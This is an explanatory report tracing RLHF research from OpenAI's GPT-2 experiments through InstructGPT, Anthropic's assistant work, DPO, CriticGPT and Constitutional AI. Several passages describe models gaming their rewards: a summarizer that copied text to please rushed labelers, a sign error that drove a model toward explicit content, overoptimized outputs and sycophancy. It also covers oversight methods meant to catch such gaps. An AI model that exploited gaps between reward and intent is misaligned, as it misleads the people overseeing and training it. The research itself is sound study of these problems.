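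Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate. According to Christiano, Irving was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the right place to do this. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, before the amplification prototype, but he later judged that his estimates for both were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Part of the work was building infrastructure for large language models, because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2 in parallel.

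The team's first paper came out in September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on two kinds of task. In one, the model continued a book passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In the other, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. Labelers hired through the company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

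On the style tasks, labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Increasing the number to 20,000 made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a model for cheerfulness using an automatic classifier that could tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on human comparisons to this one 77% of the time.

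### A summarizer that copied

The team used 60,000 comparisons for summarization, collected while the model trained. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to those written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles.

But the model mostly copied. In its summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences came word for word from the article, and in its summaries of Reddit posts, 71% came word for word from the post. It had some skill in choosing what to copy. It began 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% when the article opened with an uninformative label such as "Winner:". Yet a program that always printed the first three sentences won 55% of the comparisons against it on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

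Copying has the advantage of keeping summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries, and found 29 and 26 accurate. A model trained only to imitate human summaries produced 19 and 8 accurate ones, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The instructions told labelers to penalize false statements but did not mention copying.

This does not explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes this to haste. Labelers wanted to work quickly, and checking for copied text is much faster than checking facts, so they could save time by selecting any summary that copied. If so, the reward model learned what the labelers rewarded, as it was built to do, but this differed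 from what the researchers wanted.

There were early signs of this in the data. When two of the researchers independently picked the best of four outputs, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. A researcher and a hired labeler agreed only around 40% of the time. Collecting comparisons during training made the disagreement harder to fix, because labelers had to answer within about 30 minutes, and a careless worker's choices could be in the reward model before anyone noticed. The team decided to collect future data in large batches.

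### The sign error

During the same project, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the two errors combined so that the penalty still worked. In the notation used earlier, the model was in effect maximizing

net reward = −r(answer) − β × drift

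Training therefore pushed the model toward the text that people would like least, while keeping it fluent. The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to halt a run that had gone wrong, like the cord that lets any worker in Toyota's factories stop the production line. The episode did no harm outside the laboratory, but it shows a risk of good reward models. A model that accurately describes what people want also describes what they don't want, and here a coding error was enough to train the system to produce the latter.

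Ziegler and colleagues, who were safety researchers, said their work mattered for both capabilities and safety. For capabilities, they described the commercial promise of RLHF three years before ChatGPT, singling out dialogue because the goal of a conversation is difficult to define without the person taking part in it. For safety, they called the work a step towards amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, all of which need people and models to communicate in language.

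### Summaries that people preferred

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In the team's next project, in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues went back to summarizing Reddit posts and tried to fix the labeling. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the reason to rush. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the researchers also trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held one-on-one video calls with them, and monitored how often their choices matched the researchers' own.

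The models were larger too. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat one with 12 billion parameters trained only to imitate. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. A model with 6.7 billion parameters won 70% of such comparisons. Labelers tended to like longer summaries, however, and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. After the researchers corrected for length, the figure fell to 65%, so length accounted for about a quarter of the model's margin above 50%.

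The models also did well on news articles, although all of the human feedback had been about Reddit posts, which were less than half as long and written in a very different style. After the same correction for length, labelers rated the larger model's summaries above the ones written by people. This suggests that the reward model had learned something about good summaries in general, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer had learned a trick that suited its labelers.

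These wins were over fairly weak baselines, because Reddit users write their summaries quickly and the models trained by imitation had learned from those summaries. To save money, the team did not test how well a model would do if it were trained to imitate well-written summaries collected on a similar budget. Labelers gave the best model's summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time, and some were still inaccurate.

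The team also measured how the quality of summaries changed as it optimized a model harder against its reward model. It trained several versions with different values of β, the weight on the drift penalty, and asked labelers to judge the results. The best summaries had a predicted reward about equal to that of the top 1% of human-written ones. Further optimization raised the predicted reward but made the summaries worse, a pattern that later researchers measured more generally. In one example, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The overoptimized summary describes a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and it ends in a string of swearwords.

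Christiano recalls that the team polished the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which produced InstructGPT. Others worked on simple tasks whose results people needed AI help to judge, starting with summaries of whole books. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the team.

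### What the judges could see

The four projects showed that human judgement is not too expensive to train on. A few hours of work by people with no technical background could train a game-playing agent, and 80 well-managed contractors were enough for a useful summarizer. The full plan also requires reward modeling to work in a single step. The evidence for this is favorable but less clear, because in every project at least one system learned to exploit a gap between what earned reward and what the researchers wanted.

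The researchers noticed these gaps because they could check the results some other way. Atari games have a score, anyone who knew about the camera angle could see that the robot's hand was empty, and Ziegler and colleagues could read a news article and its summary in a few minutes. If nobody on the team had been able to judge the task, a model that won 96% of its comparisons against human writers would have looked like a success.

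The remedies relied on the same advantage, since drawing white lines in the robot's scene and supervising labelers more closely both helped the judges see something the researchers already knew. None of the four projects tested whether RLHF works when nobody knows the right answer. OpenAI raised this problem in 2020, giving the example of questions whose answers would take a person a lot of research to check. It proposed giving the judges tools, including AI models that would also learn from human feedback.

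## What reward training added to supervised fine-tuning

By 2020 OpenAI had used RLHF to train a summarizer, and people preferred its summaries to those of models trained only to imitate examples. But customers ask language models for much more than summaries, and the criticism that RLHF sped up AI depends on how much it improved responses to those other requests. If imitating good answers works nearly as well, companies could have built useful assistants without reward models, and RLHF research would have made less difference.

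### InstructGPT against its alternatives

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They tested the models on requests from customers whose prompts they had kept out of the training data. Of the prompts they categorized, 46% asked the model to generate text such as a story, 12% asked open questions, and 11% asked for ideas.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, GPT-3 given a prompt, and GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. To find the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make GPT-3 treat a request as an instruction. They kept the text that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

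Labelers liked InstructGPT best, followed by the supervised model, prompted GPT-3, and plain GPT-3. At the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model about 73% of the time, a less well-known figure that isolates the effect of reward training. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the reward model and reinforcement learning clearly added something that imitation had not.

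These percentages do not show how much each step improved the outputs. InstructGPT beat the supervised model slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3, even though the supervised model ranked above prompted GPT-3. The margins of error overlap, which may explain the discrepancy.

The comparison also favored InstructGPT because it learned from the contractors' rankings as well as their example answers, while the supervised model learned only from the examples. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how well a supervised model would have done with an equal amount of extra human work. Preference data did have some influence on the supervised model, though, because the team used reward model scores to decide which version of it to keep.

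The choice of example answers also mattered a lot. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models won only 30% and 27% of their comparisons with the supervised model trained on 13,000 prompts. Public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short-answer questions, but such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. A company could therefore have improved considerably on these models by collecting better examples, before training any reward model.

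Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a twelfth of the RLHF run, and both were small next to GPT-3's training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. They presented this as good news for safety, since developers are more likely to adopt a cheap method, but it also means that RLHF was a cheap way to improve a product.

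### Which large model the small one beat

The project's most quoted result is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model. The result's implications for RLHF depend on whether the larger model was plain GPT-3 or the supervised version.

According to the caption of the paper's first figure, the small InstructGPT beat "the 175B GPT-3". According to the text, this holds even when GPT-3 has a prompt with examples, and the two models differ only in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data, which would be untrue if the larger model had also been fine-tuned. A reader who looks only at the figure's axis could conclude that InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, because the figure plots how often labelers preferred each model to that one.

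The figure compares each model with the supervised model. Suppose plain GPT-3 won 20% of its comparisons with the supervised model and the small InstructGPT won 40%. The small InstructGPT would rank above GPT-3 but still lose to the supervised model more often than it won.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes OpenAI's announcement of the result and inserts a note saying that the larger model had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning". He uses the result to argue against Christiano's view that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. Going by the paper's wording, his reading of the result is mistaken. The comparison shows the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so it cannot show that RLHF is worth a hundredfold increase in size over supervised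 fine-tuning alone.

Other evidence better supports Ngo's broader point. The 73% win rate against the supervised model shows that RLHF improved on imitation. OpenAI's 2020 summarizer also beat a supervised model about nine times its size. This is the kind of comparison Ngo describes, but it was limited to summaries.

### Whose preferences the model learned

The labelers who judged InstructGPT were the same ones it was trained to please. In a footnote, Ngo reports that Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, worried that the model was probably overfit to them. He finds this plausible but thinks it makes little difference to his argument. If Barnes is right, the win rates overstate how much other people would have liked the model.

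As a check, Ouyang and colleagues hired another group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals.

The check is weaker evidence about people in general, because both groups came from the same hiring companies. The original labelers had also passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their choices matched the researchers'. They followed the researchers' written instructions and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to these labelers' preferences and, indirectly, to their own preferences as researchers.

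Some of InstructGPT's habits probably came from the instructions given to labelers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors that might matter. The researchers suspect it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers following those instructions would not necessarily have counted the hedging as a fault.

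### What happened on standard tests

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on automatically graded public tests. The table shows results for the largest models, and only the TruthfulQA prompts included worked examples. The last column shows the final InstructGPT, which was trained with some text prediction mixed in.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF alone | Final InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
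| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer or translation, with 100 as a perfect match.

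Reinforcement learning caused most of the decline in translation performance, and mixing text prediction into the training recovered much of it. On DROP, however, nearly all of the decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning. With worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model scored 35.9 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so fine-tuning had probably made the model worse at producing the expected answer format rather than at reading and counting.

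TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The supervised model gave true answers 52% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3, but nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. Almost all of the increase in answers that were both true and informative came from reward training. The size of this gain is uncertain because the scores in the table come from an automatic grader, and two colleagues pointed out to the researchers that it overstated RLHF's gains. InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 in human evaluations, but nearly three times as often in the automatic scoring.

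### Larger models lose less

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by safety training an "alignment tax". Two papers from Anthropic measured how this tax changes with model size.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, started with a method that needs no training. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and put them in front of each request. They tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, this prompt made small models noticeably worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it made models of every size slightly worse.

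People significantly preferred the prompted models in conversation. A few good examples can therefore give a base model much of what makes it feel like an assistant, without any reward model. The researchers still expected prompting to have serious limits, because it might only teach a model to imitate what its training data already contained. For example, a model imitating a helpful person might imply that it could book a flight.

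They also studied when learning from comparisons works better than imitation. They trained some models to imitate good examples and others to score the better of two examples higher, then measured how accurately each type identified the better option. On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarizing, the models trained on comparisons did much better, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. On tasks with only two outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests, the models trained on comparisons did little better than those trained to imitate.

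This experiment measured how well models recognize good work, but did not use reinforcement learning to improve their output. Askell and colleagues expected recognition and improvement to be closely related, since a model can only learn from a reward that distinguishes good behavior from bad. If so, RLHF should help most with tasks such as writing and giving advice, which made up much of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

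In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave models of different sizes standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Small models got worse after RLHF. The two largest, with about 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, got better on every test except TriviaQA when the prompt contained no worked examples. When it did contain them, the large models performed about as well as before RLHF.

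The same pattern appeared in programming when Bai and colleagues gave the usual RLHF training to models they had already trained on Python code. The RLHF data included almost no conversations about code, yet the larger models became better at writing functions, while the smaller ones became worse. The researchers thought the larger models had probably become better at following instructions in general, which fits OpenAI's view that this training mostly unlocks existing abilities.

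Two details of the method may have exaggerated the importance of model size. The crowdworkers gave feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models best. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Bai and colleagues had no supervised fine-tuning stage, which is a more serious limitation for the question of what RLHF adds to imitation. They compared their RLHF models with base models and with models trained to behave as though the 14 conversations were always in their prompt. Their results therefore show that a large model can keep its abilities through RLHF, but not that RLHF adds more ability than training on good answers would.

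They came closer to testing this by hiring professional writers to write high-quality replies as the assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the best RLHF model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. This suggests that RLHF can produce answers people like better than the examples a model would imitate in supervised fine-tuning, although the researchers warned that the result might not reflect real-world tasks.

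One reason this can happen is that people can compare new replies as the model improves. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week on comparisons of the latest models' replies. To check that this helped, they trained two models on datasets of equal size, one with comparisons of only early models' replies and one that also included later models' replies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. But judging became harder as the replies improved. The reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for replies from early models and 67% for replies from the latest ones.

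Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a large model without this kind of training, since it made models easier to use and barely reduced their abilities.

### What preference training does now

Developers have since changed the recipe a great deal. Lambert, who helped build several open models, divides the years after ChatGPT into rough phases. In 2023, many open projects made better chatbots with simple supervised fine-tuning, while others tried to reproduce RLHF. In 2024, most open models used a simpler method for learning from preferences. In 2025, attention moved to rewards that a program can check, and in 2026 to training models as agents that act over many steps.

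The simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximize r(answer) − β × drift. For the model that does this best, an answer's reward always equals β × drift plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, so β × drift can replace the reward in the formula for fitting a reward model:

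loss = −log sigmoid(β × drift(chosen) − β × drift(rejected))

At the start of training, both drifts are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer more likely, with a drift of 2, and the rejected one less likely, with a drift of −3. The drifts then differ by 5, multiplying by β gives 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance, though it is far simpler and takes far less compute. DPO is not RLHF by this report's definition, but it uses the same kind of data, and its formula comes from RLHF's objective. Its success suggests that much of what RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning comes from the comparisons, and a smaller part from reinforcement learning.

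Verifiable rewards are a larger change. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. The reinforcement learning algorithms are the same as in RLHF, but nobody has to compare answers or train a reward model. The model being trained has no reward model errors to exploit, so developers can train it for much longer. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and its scores were still rising when the team had to stop.

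Lambert's figures show how the balance of data between training stages has changed. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 100,000 comparisons. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million of each, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. That last stage can use a lot of computing even with a few thousand prompts, because a model can write many long attempts at each problem. Lambert says computing has increased at every stage, with a growing share going to verifiable rewards, though he gives no percentage.

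Training still uses human preferences in 2026, though Lambert says work on them is advancing much more slowly than the rest of the field and no longer receives most of its attention. Preferences are still useful for judging qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and whether advice is helpful. Askell and colleagues found that comparisons had the greatest advantage over imitation in this kind of case.

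Researchers still dispute whether any of this training creates new abilities. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, argued that models learn almost all of their knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches them which format to use with people. Lambert thinks this understates the contribution of the later stages. In his view, the base model limits what later training can achieve, but early recipes left much of its ability unused. He leaves open whether long reinforcement learning runs with verifiable rewards do more than draw out abilities the base model already has.

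The shift to verifiable rewards weakens the link between RLHF and recent progress, because models can now improve at mathematics and programming without human comparisons. A link remains because developers had already learned to run reinforcement learning on large language models by building RLHF systems. These figures don't measure how much later verifiable rewards would have arrived without that experience.

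### When a safety score measures ability

The case for RLHF as safety work depends partly on what counts as safer. Following instructions better can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on the instruction. When Ouyang and colleagues told the largest models to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.20, slightly below GPT-3's 0.23. When they told the models to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 scored 0.29. The researchers wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they followed harmful instructions.

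In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked more generally whether safety tests measure anything other than ability. They gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (70.8%). They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, where 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. They also compared the safety rankings with a ranking by the amount of computing used to train each model.

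| Test (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: quality of conversation, judged by AI | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena: votes by users | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| ETHICS: recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs: avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
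| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI: avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they examined correlated closely with models' general ability. These included the tests most like the evidence for InstructGPT, which measure whether people prefer a model's answers and whether it avoids common misconceptions. A company could raise such scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

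For comparison, they note that the capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. That standard is somewhat too low, and it makes the preference tests look like ordinary tests of ability. A combined score that accounts for 70.8% of the variation should correlate with its components at around 84%, the square root of 0.708. By that higher standard, MT-Bench comes close to being a capability test, while Chatbot Arena leaves more room for other factors, such as style.

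A correlation across models also cannot show what a particular kind of training does to one model. More capable models score higher on TruthfulQA, but InstructGPT improved on GPT-3's score without being any larger. Ren and colleagues recognize that researchers can avoid this problem by holding the model constant, but doubt that people will keep doing so once a test becomes popular. Their results are therefore a good reason to distrust a company that cites a new model's high preference scores as evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence that RLHF itself added nothing to safety.

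The negative correlations point to problems that greater ability does not solve. More capable chat models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, which is a form of sycophancy. The correlation was almost the same in base models, which have had no preference training, at −65.6%. RLHF may still make sycophancy worse, since people may reward agreement, but it cannot be the only reason that more capable models show more of it.

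Ren and colleagues extend their criticism to scalable oversight, the research meant to keep human judgement reliable as AI becomes more capable. Two of its common tests are GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages. Scores on them correlate with capability at 77.7% and 88.8%, and they conclude that many methods presented as oversight are general improvements in ability. This objection is fair against any project that reports only how many questions a model answers correctly, but weaker against an experiment that measures how much more accurately a person judges the answers with an AI's help. A more capable model could also be better at misleading that person.

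## Attempts at the recursive step

In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that it was valuable to develop RLHF early "to get started on the next thing", meaning methods such as debate and recursive reward modeling. His defense works only if researchers went on to build those methods and the head start helped them. OpenAI published its first large attempt in September 2021, about six months before the InstructGPT paper.

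### Summarizing a book in pieces

Anyone who wants to judge a summary of a novel has to read the novel first. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues report that this took OpenAI's contractors more than 12 hours on average, and that writing a summary took another hour. The researchers avoided this by training GPT-3 on much smaller tasks. A fixed program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, the model summarizes the result, and the process repeats until one summary covers the whole book. An average book yields about 200 passages and 20 second-level tasks, usually with two more levels above them. For each task the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level, so that it has a rough account of what has happened so far.

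The training followed OpenAI's 2020 method for summaries, starting with imitation of labelers' examples and then using RLHF. A single task took a labeler less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a book.

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, though, the human summaries were much better, and the model's often read like lists of events.

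The project also compared reward training with imitation using the same number of human labels, which the earlier summarization work had not done. For a 6-billion-parameter model summarizing short passages, 5,000 examples plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 examples, but 10,000 of each worked significantly better than 20,000 examples. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as examples, so the advantage per hour of work was larger.

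Labelers rated the combined, full-book summaries lower than the summaries for any of the separate tasks, because mistakes at the bottom of the tree carry upwards. For example, someone in *Pride and Prejudice* invites the main character to dance by asking for her hand. Without the rest of the chapter, the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. Labelers also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the training signal got worse towards the top of the tree.

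Training on the whole tree of tasks worked no better than training on only the first group of passages in each book and the summary that combines them. The last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. Errors accumulated from level to level in this project, a possibility Leike had left open in 2019.

Whether the project counts as recursive reward modeling depends on what the lower-level summaries are for. In the 2018 proposal, a plot summary helps a user evaluate a novel. In the book project, labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. If a lower-level summary mentioned a marriage proposal, the labeler had reason to reward a higher-level one for repeating it. The researchers had divided up the task of writing a summary,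 and during training nobody judged the final summary against the book.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe a version they did not use, in which labelers would judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book, using the lower-level summaries as help and consulting the original text when something looked wrong. They thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They chose the simpler design because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and because the alternative would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

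### Models that criticize summaries

OpenAI's next project dealt with evaluation directly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in short summaries that answer a question about a passage. Labelers looked for flaws in the summaries, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to notice.

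Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws. They found the deliberate flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers without help. The people who wrote those summaries judged 71% of the helped labelers' criticisms valid, against 73% for unaided labelers, so the helped labelers had not simply accepted bad suggestions. Help also lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In RLHF, a reward model trained on the unaided ratings would have learned to overrate the model's summaries.

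Even with help, labelers missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time. The task was also fairly easy, since people could do it in about ten minutes without AI, and most of the additional flaws were minor. The experiment therefore shows that criticism can make people more careful, but it is weaker evidence that criticism helps with work they could not judge at all.

A second experiment tested whether models point out all the flaws they can recognize. The model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw or its written criticisms, which a person rated for severity. If the estimates lead to better choices than the criticisms do, the model has information about quality that its criticisms leave out.

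On summaries the estimates did lead to better choices, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Among the artificial tasks, the gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but the criticisms worked better than the estimates on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues point out that some of the gap on summaries may not involve hidden knowledge of flaws. For example, a model might recognize a careless labeler's writing style and mark the answer down without identifying anything wrong with it.

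The gap is a problem for recursive reward modeling because a person can act only on flaws that the helper reports. Larger models were better at criticizing their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. But the researchers had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, since they had trained the critic only by imitation. They also did not train anything on the assisted judgements, but suggested doing so as a next step.

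### CriticGPT and its false alarms

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) described RLHF as the first level of a hierarchy and people judging with the help of an AI assistant as the second. He said that methods for reaching the second level were still "kind of ideas" and that nobody knew how well they worked. Higher levels worried him more, because people would have to rely on assistants whose work they could not check. He also said that a system might detect that a task was beyond its judges and then behave in any way at all.

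In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that RLHF would not scale, because it assumes people understand in detail what a system is doing. He called scalable oversight the natural continuation of RLHF.

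The team tried the second level on real programming requests from ChatGPT's training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from these rankings through ordinary RLHF.

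The inserted bugs gave contractors something specific to look for. They often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. Contractors struggled to judge the critics reliably unless they already knew part of the answer, whereas the 2018 plan assumed that people could judge the first helpers without assistance.

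Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match this result.

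CriticGPT also reports nonexistent bugs and complains about trivial ones much more often than people do. McAleese and colleagues chart these rates without giving the numbers, but describe the absolute rate as "still quite high". In one published example, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program written by a person and raised at least one false alarm.

Critiques that listed more problems usually found more bugs but also raised more false alarms. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and favoring longer or shorter ones. They did not know which balance would produce the best training data, and finding out would have required a separate, expensive round of RLHF for each setting.

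People helped mainly by removing bad comments. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer false alarms. Contractors preferred these joint critiques to purely human ones 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. If it had flagged half of the answers, for example, contractors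 would have found such problems in 12% of all answers, though it is still useful to show contractors where to look.

In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was due to an imbalance in compute, because they had generated a great many solutions to find wrong ones that looked right, while the critic made one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning creates a similar imbalance, since a model in training tries many answers and learns to repeat those that its judge accepts.

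The project ended without testing whether it had achieved its purpose. McAleese and colleagues wanted to train one model on judgements made with critiques and another on judgements made without them, then compare the code each wrote, but this was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but noted that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. They called critique "only the first step of recursive reward modeling" and did not know whether it would work for later steps.

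### When an AI gives the verdict

Anthropic tried a different way of using AI in evaluation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. Instead, people wrote a list of about ten principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

In the first of the method's two stages, an assistant already trained by RLHF to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then have it criticize its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. For example, when asked for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, the assistant first names an app. The criticism is that breaking in would invade the neighbor's privacy, and the new answer advises against it. After several rounds with different principles, the researchers train a base model to imitate the final versions.

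The second stage is RLHF with an AI model making some of the comparisons. The new model writes two answers to a request, and the AI model picks the better one according to a principle. A reward model learns from these choices and from human comparisons for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that Anthropic had trained on human labels for harm. It explained its objections when it refused harmful requests, while the earlier assistants often gave evasive answers because crowdworkers had rewarded such answers. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the new method, since the researchers had told crowdworkers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

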